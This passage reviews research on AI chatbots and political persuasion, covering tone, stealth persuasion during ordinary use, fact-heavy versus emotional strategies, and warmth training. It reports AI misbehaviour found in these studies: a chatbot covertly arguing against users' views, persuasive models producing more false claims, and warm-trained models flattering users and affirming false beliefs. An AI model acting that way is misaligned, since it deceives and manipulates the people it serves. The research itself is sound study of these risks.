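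The effect on empathy depended on which side people argued. Right after the task, people who had defended their own view in conversation with the AI understood the other side's perspective much better than those who had defended it in an essay (d = 0.74). Among people who played devil's advocate, those who wrote an essay alone understood it better than those who argued with the AI (d = 0.53). People who have to find the other side's best arguments on their own probably think harder about them than people who are busy answering an AI.

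In Walter's first experiment, participants' warmth towards people with very different opinions didn't change, and neither did their belief that such people share their moral values. Those who talked to the persuading chatbot did report understanding such people better. The second experiment didn't find that gain in understanding, but the AI chat raised belief in shared values by 2.9 points out of 100. Warmth rose by 2.5 points after the AI chat and fell by 2.7 after the human chat, which might suggest that disagreeing about politics with an AI is better for warmth than disagreeing with a person.

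The groups' different starting points are evidence against that reading. Before the conversation, participants who knew they would talk with a person rated opponents at 57, compared with 48 in the AI group. Afterward, the ratings were about 54 and 50. Walter attributes the initial gap to the prospect of meeting a real opponent, which apparently made people more generous. The human chats reduced some of that generosity but still left people warmer, on average, than the AI chats did.

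None of Walter's conversations clearly changed behavior. In the first experiment, very few people followed a link to contact their representative in Congress. In the second, participants could give part of a dollar to someone on the other side of the issue, and they gave between 20 and 25 cents whichever version they had received.

### The tone of each chatbot

Walter's two chatbots had almost the same style instructions, which were to use simple, friendly language and address the participant directly. Both prompts included the sentence "They must like you after this interaction". Friendliness therefore can't explain the persuading chatbot's success, because the unsuccessful one was just as friendly.

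The validating chatbot was instructed to ask affirming questions and never challenge people's beliefs. Participants enjoyed talking to it more, trusted it more and felt that it dealt better with their concerns, but they learned less from it. In the second experiment, learning and trust predicted who moved towards the middle, while enjoyment didn't once Walter controlled for the other two. These are correlations, and people who have just changed their minds may report having learned more. But they are consistent with the evidence on conspiracy theories, where facts mattered much more than rapport.

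Because Kim and colleagues told all four of their chatbots to stay civil, politeness can't explain why an agreeing opponent did more than a disagreeing one. But civility may have been necessary for any of the effects, and the study had no rude chatbot to test this. The best hint comes from the disagreeing opponent, which narrowed the gap in warmth by three points even though it behaved as people would expect an opponent to. That effect disappeared when the researchers limited the analysis to the 1,456 participants who had correctly identified their chatbot's stance.

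Kim and colleagues suspect that the instruction to stay civil produced this effect. Some people may have mistaken courtesy for partial agreement, which would explain why the effect disappeared among those who saw the disagreement clearly. Courtesy could also surprise people, since many partisans expect hostility from the other side. The researchers list unusual warmth as one way an opponent might defy expectations, but they did not test it.

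Of the three studies, only the one by Zhu and colleagues varied the chatbot's tone. About half of the people who talked to the AI got an adversarial chatbot, and the rest got a collaborative one, which used openings such as "Help me see what I'm missing". Among people defending their own view, dislike of opponents relative to people on their own side fell by 0.34 standard deviations after an adversarial debate and by 0.27 after a collaborative discussion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the adversarial chatbot would backfire with this group. An adversarial debate with someone defending their own view is the situation closest to an ordinary argument with a chatbot, in which a user states a real opinion and the AI disputes it.

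Among devil's advocates, the collaborative style did improve feelings towards opponents more than the adversarial style (d = 0.26), with advantages of similar size for empathy and support for democratic norms. But in these conversations the chatbot was defending the participant's real opinion. When a collaborative chatbot looked for common ground and asked about its own blind spots, it was showing participants that their side had some, so the two styles differed in content as much as in tone. The researchers also ran many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so a few of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

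Hruschka and Appel, by contrast, found that a listening chatbot left people clearly warmer towards opponents than a blunt one did. The two results are hard to reconcile exactly. Zhu and colleagues' adversarial chatbot was part of a game that participants had agreed to play, involving an imaginary party and an outspoken acquaintance, and people may accept sharp replies in a game that they would resent from an assistant.

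### Did the effects last?

Walter contacted participants again after an average of 29 days, under a different researcher's name and with a survey that looked unrelated to the first. About 70% took part. Those who had talked to the persuading chatbot were still closer to the middle on Ukraine than those who had talked to the validating one. The original conversation had affected the people who returned about as much as everyone else, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

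The changes in feelings were less durable. Kim and colleagues also disguised their follow-up, which 82% of participants completed at least four weeks later. By then, the differences in warmth had disappeared. The only clear effect left was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still thought their own party stood further from them on the issue, by 3.9 points.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the improvement among people who had defended their own view was gone two weeks later. This was a demanding test because the follow-up questions were about opponents on a new topic, and someone could feel better about supporters of postal voting but no better about supporters of the Ukraine war. The shift in opinion didn't spread to other issues even on the first day.

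On one measure, the general tendency to take other people's perspectives, devil's advocates showed the opposite pattern. Their scores didn't change during the first session but rose slightly over the following two weeks. The researchers think arguments people produce themselves may keep influencing them after the discomfort has faded. However, they hadn't planned this analysis in advance and had only ten returning essay writers for comparison.

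Changes of opinion seem to outlast changes of feeling, though three trials are too few to establish this. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, belief stayed lower for two months, while in Argyle and colleagues' experiment, improved attitudes to opponents had faded within three months. If the pattern holds, a respectful tone may not reduce polarization for long, because tone has so far affected feelings more than opinions.

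### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All of these experiments put people into a political conversation they might never have started. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

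| | Change in attitude | Change on a two-way policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation was about as effective as those in other laboratory studies, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the small effect of stealth persuasion. That effect may even be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations in a simple comparison of two of them, although adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce that figure.

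Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Users have to raise the subject themselves, and most seldom do. Zu found political content in 3.9% of chatbot conversations. At that rate, someone who started 100 conversations in eight weeks would have about four with political content, and perhaps none about the policy in question.

A rough calculation shows how far this could go. If most users never have the argument, the average effect is approximately:

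average effect = share of users who have the argument × effect on each of them

If the stealth chatbot was as persuasive as the open one whenever it presented an argument, it reached about 9% of users (0.034 / 0.36). The true share could be higher, because an argument slipped into help with another task probably persuades less than a full conversation. A user who wants a budget spreadsheet has little reason to weigh a remark about tariffs, whereas a participant in a persuasion experiment reads several rounds of argument on a single subject.

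Secrecy is a less likely explanation, because Costello and colleagues found that announcing the AI's intention to persuade did not detectably change its effect on conspiracy beliefs. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade, so secrecy should, if anything, have given the stealth chatbot an advantage.

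Timing may account for some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, while the effect of an argument the stealth chatbot made in its second week had more than a month to fade. Walter's follow-up suggests that some persuasion lasts a month, so fading is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Others had reached a similar conclusion because AI was not visibly persuading people outside the laboratory. Shortly before Kalla's results appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AIs "can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks it may be harder to turn this ability into real influence.

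The field experiment is limited too, because it covered only one kind of economic policy, and people may discuss abortion, immigration or a coming election with a chatbot more often. It also provides little evidence about users who go looking for an argument. The open conversation is the better guide to what will happen when someone starts a chat by declaring that nuclear power should be banned and asks the AI to respond.

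### What the gap means for research on tone

The simplest lesson is to expect smaller effects in ordinary use than in experiments. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, people who talked to the listening chatbot felt warmer towards opponents than those who talked to the blunt one, by about half a standard deviation. If ordinary use dilutes that effect as much as it diluted persuasion, the average across all users would be about 0.05 standard deviations, too small for most experiments to detect. The effect of tone on opinions was already close to zero in the laboratory.

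That calculation assumes that tone matters only during an argument, and it may also matter before one. Ordinary users can break off an irritating conversation, and they can decide not to raise politics with that chatbot again. In an invented example, 10% of users have a real argument with a blunt chatbot and 15% have one with a respectful chatbot, because fewer of them give up. Each argument moves opinions by 0.36 standard deviations whatever the tone:

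blunt: 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036

respectful: 0.15 × 0.36 = 0.054

The respectful chatbot changes opinions 50% more than the other one, although a laboratory experiment would find no difference between them. Hruschka and Appel also found that tone had its largest effect on willingness to continue, so it is plausible that tone changes opinions in this way, but nobody has measured by how much.

Kim and colleagues tested four chatbots, and participants were most satisfied with the ally who agreed with them. People who talked to the other three trusted AI less afterwards and were less willing to have such a discussion again. Walter's participants likewise preferred the chatbot that validated them to the one that changed some of their minds. A company that adjusted its chatbot to keep people talking might therefore end up with one that agrees with them. Its users would then have more political conversations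 but meet fewer counterarguments. A respectful tone would increase exposure to other views only if the chatbot kept disagreeing.

Tone also differs from political argument because it is present in every conversation, even one about fixing a spreadsheet. Kalla's stealth chatbot could argue about economic policy only when the policy came up. Eight weeks of the same tone could build trust and make a later argument more persuasive, or users could stop noticing it. Kalla varied whether the chatbot argued but not its tone, while Hruschka and Appel, Velez and Liu, and Zhu and colleagues varied tone in studies of one or two sessions. Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving people chatbots with different tones for several weeks, recording how often contested subjects came up and how soon users dropped them, and measuring opinions and feelings some time after the last conversation.

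## Do emotional appeals persuade better than facts?

An AI that supplies facts changes opinions on policy more than one that tells stories or appeals to people's values. Facts don't have this advantage when the aim is to get people to act, and in conversations between humans, personal stories have sometimes worked better.

Conspiracy belief fell much less when the AI had to argue without facts, but a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and evidence can refute it. Whether a country should admit more refugees also depends on what people value and whom they feel for, so emotional appeals might be more persuasive on questions like that. To test this, researchers have told models which kind of argument to use. These experiments give only indirect evidence about tone, because an emotional appeal can be made in any tone.

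### Eight ways to argue for a policy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest test, a set of three experiments with 42,357 adults in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 policy positions, such as lifting the two-child limit on benefits, and rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

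The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The table shows how much more or less persuasive the model was with each instruction than with a plain instruction to be persuasive, averaged over the three experiments. The counts of checkable claims come from the third experiment, which used only leading models of the time.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Difference in persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation |
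|---|---|---|---|
| Information | lead with new facts and studies, not emotional appeals | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | mix any of the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | show that similar people support the policy | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain | be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | tell a moving story about someone | −0.02 | 6.9 |
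| Moral reframing | link the policy to the user's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | ask, listen and validate first, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

All the strategies changed opinions. Compared with the control group, the plain instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points, the information strategy by 10.6 and deep canvassing by about 7. The choice of strategy therefore mattered less than having the conversation. Because there were so many participants, the estimates are precise, and storytelling is very unlikely to have been more than half a point better or worse than the plain instruction.

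The number of facts may explain most of these differences. In the third experiment, the information strategy produced 19.4 more claims per conversation than deep canvassing. At 0.30 points of persuasion per additional claim, the expected gap between them is:

19.4 × 0.30 ≈ 5.8 points

The actual gap in that experiment was 6.3 points, which leaves little of it to attribute to the listening itself. The researchers estimated the 0.30 figure from the same strategies, so this is not an independent check. The social norms strategy is also an exception to the pattern. In the third experiment, it produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain instruction but persuaded slightly less, perhaps because learning that other people support a policy gives no reason why the policy is good.

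The AI versions of the emotional strategies may also have been poor copies of the human ones. Human storytellers can draw on their own lives, but the model was prompted to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, which in practice meant inventing a person. Human deep canvassers exchange experiences with voters, while the AI version mainly asked questions and paraphrased the answers before it began to argue. The researchers warn that their results apply to these strategies as language models carry them out, and that people may see an AI as less empathic than a person.

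### The cost in accuracy

The information strategy, which persuaded best, also led the most persuasive models to make more false claims. An automated fact-checker, whose scores closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under the other strategies and 62% under the information strategy. For GPT-4.5, it dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The test was lenient, since any claim that scored above 50 out of 100 counted as accurate.

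With about 25 claims per conversation under the information strategy and 9.4 under the others, GPT-4o made roughly:

information: 15.5 accurate and 9.5 inaccurate claims

other strategies: 7.3 accurate and 2.1 inaccurate claims

Its users therefore received about twice as many true claims, but more than four times as many false ones.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A version of Llama, an open model from Meta, persuaded no better when the researchers told it that it could invent evidence, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, however, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that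 "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A more likely explanation is that a model prompted to produce more facts runs out of well-established ones.

People are poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (r = 0.05).

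AI models can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, training open models to imitate successful conversations made them about 5 percentage points more accurate without changing how well they persuaded. By contrast, choosing the reply that another model predicted would be most persuasive raised persuasion by 2.3 points but lowered accuracy by 2.2.

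Telling stories isn't necessarily more honest than listing doubtful statistics. A fact-checker can test a child poverty statistic, but not an anecdote about an unnamed mother who can't feed her third child. The accuracy figures may therefore be too high for strategies that rely on stories.

### Listening with the same arguments

The AI that listened in the British experiments also gave fewer facts. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came closer to separating the two. In May 2024, GPT-4 argued against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on the place of teachers' personal politics in the classroom. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control condition or to one of four approaches:

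- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly
- a six-turn motivational interview, which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change position

All four approaches shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for tailoring, conversation or motivational interviewing. The researchers had expected each approach to persuade more than the one before it. Their checks showed that the approaches differed in presentation but made similar arguments of similar quality. Together with the British results, this suggests that deep canvassing did poorly because it left out facts, and that listening itself did little harm.

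The two projects are only loosely comparable because they used different models, issues and prompts. The American experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, which is at least half the full effect, so listening might still have a modest advantage or disadvantage. The shift in opinions also didn't reliably make people more respectful towards opponents. Argyle and colleagues found weaker and inconsistent effects on democratic reciprocity, which had improved in the group's earlier experiment with reworded messages.

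### Voters, debaters and canvassers

Choosing a candidate might leave more room for emotion than judging a policy, since voters also respond to character. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for the leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

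Arguments based on facts and evidence, including arguments about policy, persuaded participants more than arguments about a candidate's personality, according to Nature Asia (2025). The AIs that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia notes that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign.

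One result from these trials concerns tone directly. In the study's published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee summarizes an earlier draft in which politeness, facts and personalized replies were associated with larger effects, while negativity and anger were not. This evidence is weak because it comes from a summary of a draft and the links are only correlations. For example, a model may write more politely to people who are already open to its arguments.

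Human persuaders who chose their own approach were no more persuasive when they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than when they relied mainly on facts. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, compared debaters and canvassers with AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The humans reported relying more on these other approaches than on facts in 71% of their conversations. The AI, which always used the information strategy, was 6.0 points more persuasive than the humans were in those conversations.

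The storytellers were human, and their partners weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, which partly answers the objection that stories fail only because an AI tells them. But the persuaders weren't assigned a strategy at random, so some may have turned to stories when they lacked facts or faced a stubborn partner. They also reported their own strategies and may not have remembered accurately how they argued.

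When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it lost its advantage, and participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their sense of being understood fell by 7 points and their enjoyment by 6. The researchers take the larger drop in the first two ratings as evidence that information explains the AI's advantage. But participants also felt less understood, so the change wasn't confined to facts.

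It is still unclear why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering each item.

### Changing an opinion and prompting an action

Emotional appeals look better when researchers measure what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to support causes such as electoral reform and animal welfare. Those who agreed could sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

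That experiment compared eight strategies, and one of them, "emotional activation", is the most direct test of an emotional appeal in this research. In this strategy, the model was instructed to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and descriptions of injustice. Other strategies involved getting people to plan when and how they would act, make small commitments, or imagine regretting doing nothing.

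Information about the issue changed opinions most but raised signatures least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signatures most, by 23.7 points, followed by concrete plans (21.2) and commitments (20.6). Emotional activation must therefore have raised them by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so it beat information by at most 4.4 points and possibly by almost nothing.

Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Facts may be better at convincing doubters. Supporters don't need convincing and may respond more to a request that makes the next step easy. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the result may not extend to harder decisions.

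A second test of behavior shows how hard it is to separate facts from feelings. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to use concrete facts to explain what a donation would achieve. It raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. Yet the people they asked rated the AI higher than the fundraisers on arousing emotion as well as on supplying information. They may have rated a persuasive partner highly on everything, but a fact about how a pound helps a sick child can also be moving.

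### Personal stories between people

In research on human conversation, stories have a stronger effect. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), Kubin, Puryear and colleagues report 15 studies that included surveys, conversations about guns, comments on YouTube videos about abortion and transcripts of television interviews. People expected facts to earn an opponent's respect, but personal experiences earned more, especially experiences of harm. Someone who supports gun control because a relative was shot seems rational even to an opponent, and a personal experience is harder to dispute than a statistic.

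The range of methods makes this finding fairly strong, but it mainly concerns respect, so it doesn't contradict the AI experiments, which measured opinions on policy. Someone can respect an opponent more without moving towards that opponent's position, as happened with courteous counterarguments. An AI also can't easily gain respect this way, because it has no personal experiences to share, such as having a relative who was shot. It could tell someone else's story, but the listener would have to trust the AI's account.

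Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) is a more direct challenge because it measured policy attitudes and prejudice. In its first field experiment, canvassers who used arguments alone had no detectable effect on voters' attitudes to unauthorized immigrants. When they also exchanged personal stories without judging the voter, attitudes improved for at least four months. The effect was small (d = 0.08), but the experiment was randomized, and two further experiments supported the value of exchanging stories.

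The contrast with the AI version of deep canvassing could have several causes. The human canvassers' stories were real, and voters told their own in return. Attitudes towards a group of people may also depend more on empathy than opinions on rail investment do. A canvasser can't supply 20 facts in a few minutes, so the human experiment compared stories with far fewer arguments than an AI can produce.

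The persuasive effect of stories might also last longer. A University of Waterloo thesis found that only narrative arguments still had a detectable effect after seven weeks. One student thesis is limited evidence, and detecting an effect for stories but not for facts doesn't prove that the two differ. The follow-up to the contest between AI and human persuaders suggests the opposite. Five to ten months later, the effect of the fact-heavy AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. The human persuaders had relied mainly on facts in fewer than half of their conversations, and their effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

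### Inferring the effect of tone

The experiments on argument type suggest that a reply can persuade well without an intimate or emotional manner. The information prompt, which called for clear, authoritative facts and did not mention rapport, changed opinions most. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments, a drier chatbot that gave the same amount of evidence was about as persuasive as the original.

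The results don't show that warmth makes a reply less persuasive. Deep canvassing was the warmest of the eight strategies, since its prompt told the model to validate people's emotions, but it also supplied about a ninth as many claims as the information strategy, so the effect of warmth can't be separated from the effect of making fewer claims. The results also don't cover rudeness, because none of the prompts asked the model to mock or insult anyone. If a chatbot gave 20 good facts in a hostile tone, the facts might lose much of their effect.

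The closest evidence on wording comes from the contest with human experts. The AI used fewer emphatic words, such as "absolutely" or "clearly", and fewer hedges, such as "perhaps", than the humans did. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, the AI's advantage didn't shrink, so forceful wording doesn't explain why it won. But hedging is only one part of conversational receptiveness, and the researchers did not vary it at random.

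Courtesy does have a possible cost, because polite sentences take up space. The AI in that contest wrote about 294 words per reply over 6.5 turns and made around 37 claims, or one claim every 52 words. Suppose that it spent 20 words of each reply on acknowledging the user's view and kept the total length the same:

20 × 6.5 = 130 words, or about 2.5 claims

2.5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.75 points of persuasion

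That would be a small loss for an AI that moved opinions by about 13 points. The actual loss is probably smaller, since an extra claim is likely to matter less when a conversation already contains dozens. The AI could also be courteous without giving up any facts if it wrote slightly longer replies. In a 50-word reply, however, the same courtesy would take up two-fifths of the space.

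## Does warmth win trust, and at what cost to accuracy?

A warm chatbot can help calm an angry person, but agreeing with people wins their trust more reliably than warmth does. Researchers found that language models trained to sound warmer made more factual mistakes and accepted more of their users' false beliefs. If warmth makes a chatbot agree more, and agreeing makes it leave out inconvenient facts, a pleasant conversation could leave people more confident in a view than the evidence justifies.

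### Calming an angry user

UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes an experiment on emotional validation by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih, with more than 1,200 participants. Each participant wrote at least 80 words about an incident at work that had made them angry, rated their anger from 1 to 7, and discussed the incident with a chatbot. Some chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings and others did not. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to a human expert called Emily Carter. The table gives the average fall in anger.

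| | Labelled as an AI | Presented as a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Without validation | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| With validation | 1.18 | 1.49 |

Validation lowered anger by about a further quarter of a point, whether the chatbot was labeled as an AI or as an expert. But the AI without validation lowered anger by 0.92 points, so validation accounts for only about a fifth of the validating AI's effect. Some of the anger might also have faded without any conversation, but this wasn't measured because every participant had one. Users rated the validating AI as more effective than the other AI (3.8 compared with 3.45 out of 7) and saw it as more expert.

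A trial of a legal chatbot had a less encouraging result. In *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues gave 277 Chicago residents a problem about renting a home. Some looked for the answer on an FAQ page, and the rest used one of two chatbots that followed the same legal logic but worded their replies differently. The plain chatbot used phrases like "This problem can be solved". The empathetic one used phrases like "We can solve this together", thanked users for their answers and sometimes told them "We truly care about you". The researchers deliberately made some participants angry.

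Empathetic wording made the chatbot seem more helpful to both calm and angry users. It also greatly increased trust among calm users but lowered it among angry ones. The six groups had only about 46 people each, so this reversal needs to be replicated. One possible reason is that the legal chatbot used prepared expressions of care, which may sound hollow to someone furious with a landlord. Li and Shih's chatbot could respond to the details of the person's own story.

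These results only partly apply to politics. In both experiments, the chatbot helped the user with a problem someone else had caused. But a user who is angry about immigration and receives a counterargument gets sympathy and contradiction from the same chatbot. Also, Li and Shih measured anger, and a calmer person doesn't necessarily reconsider an opinion.

Validating a user's feelings can also imply agreement about the facts. In one of Li and Shih's validating messages, the chatbot said it could "really see why it's so troubling". That is harmless when the user is upset about a colleague's rudeness, but when the user is upset about a supposedly stolen election, it comes close to accepting that the election was stolen.

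### Trust in chatbots that agree and disagree

People tend to trust a chatbot less when it opposes them, but it may still influence them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 people prepared for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot that opposed their arguments, reinforced them or stayed balanced. Those who talked to the opposing chatbot trusted it less but changed their opinions more in the discussion that followed. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Walter's validating and persuading chatbots showed the same pattern.

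A chatbot that people trust less could still persuade them if they don't argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were talking either to an AI or to another person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always tried to move them to the opposite view. When people thought they were talking to an AI, they argued back less and changed their minds more.

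The reason seems to be that people think an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, many participants said that AI either can't hold a real opinion or has one fixed by its programming, and they saw little point in trying to convince it. This fits the theory of motivated reasoning, since people who don't bother to come up with rebuttals have less to defend their opinions with.

However, few people have much at stake in the best time to exercise, while they may argue about abortion with either a human or an AI. Experiments that labelled political messages as human or AI have given mixed results. Tomaino's explanation also suggests that a humble, open-sounding chatbot may seem easier to persuade, which could encourage users to argue back. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot did seem humbler than the blunt one, but it changed opinions by about the same amount, so any such effect was probably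 small or offset by something else.

### Training a model to be warm

Most of the experiments on tone set it with a system prompt. Companies can also train a model to have a particular manner. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested what else this training changes.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation, and instructed it to preserve the exact meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, training them further to imitate this style. The models were GPT-4o itself and four open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned versions seemed warmer than the originals.

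The warm versions also made more mistakes. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, from original error rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise was below 10 on all four tests, so 7.43 is the better guide to the typical effect. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives the example of a hoax that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reject the claim, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how fascinating it is.

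The researchers then added personal remarks or mistaken opinions to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original ones.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11 |
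| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who was feeling down wrote that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

Sadness widened the gap, but anger did not change it significantly. This matters for divisive issues because people arguing about guns or immigration are probably angry more often than sad.

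Agreement with users also explains only part of the loss in accuracy. In the analysis of false beliefs, warm models made 6.8 points more errors than the originals even when the user had expressed no opinion or emotion, so most of the 11-point gap did not depend on the user saying anything mistaken. The warm models seem to have become vaguer or less careful about facts in general, as well as more reluctant to contradict people.

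### Is warmth really the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches. To test whether this explained the warm versions' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. Depending on the model and the type of question, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They were lower than the warm versions' in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

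Other explanations did not account for the errors either. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only to 6.99 points.

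The most plausible cause is that people who want to keep a relationship friendly often soften unpleasant truths or tell white lies, so warm language and evasive content appear together in the text that models learn from. A model trained to write more warmly may then also become more evasive. People who rate answers during training may also reward warmth over correctness. The rewriting itself could have contributed too. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, and if some of the others had become less definite as well as warmer, the models would have learned both.

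The result may not apply to every warm chatbot. All five models date from 2024, and large companies may use more elaborate training that protects accuracy. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, GPT-4 Turbo built rapport with believers and almost all its claims were accurate, but it was arguing against a false belief, so nothing in the task encouraged it to accept what the user said.

Warm system prompts also lowered accuracy, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than those from warm training. When the user stated a false belief, the prompts lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in one model and up to 12 in another. In experiments on tone, a prompt that makes a chatbot warmer may therefore also give participants worse information. The tests used questions with clear answers, which covers many claims in political arguments but not disagreements about values.

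### From agreement to overconfidence

A chatbot can make people overconfident without stating falsehoods, by giving them only the facts that support what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to give an affirming answer whether a person asks if movies are getting longer or if movies are getting shorter.

Suppose there are six equally strong facts about a policy. Three are evidence that it works, each doubling the odds that it does, and three are evidence that it doesn't, each halving those odds. A user starts out 60% sure that the policy works, which is odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

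all six facts: 1.5 × 2³ × (1/2)³ = 1.5, or 60% sure

only the supporting facts: 1.5 × 2³ = 12, or 92% sure

Another user, who began 60% sure that the policy fails, would hear the three opposing facts and end up 92% sure that it fails. Both users have learned only true facts and reasoned correctly from them, but they have mistaken those facts for a fair sample. If they knew the chatbot had chosen the facts to suit them, they would discount what it told them.

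Most people don't seem to notice bias in a chatbot that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people in total. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also preferred the sycophantic ones and chose them more often.

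*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One version had no special instructions, one had to validate the participant's view, and one had to question it. A control group talked about dogs and cats. The second, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and healthcare.

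*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while a disagreeable one made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These effects are small, but each followed a single short conversation. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

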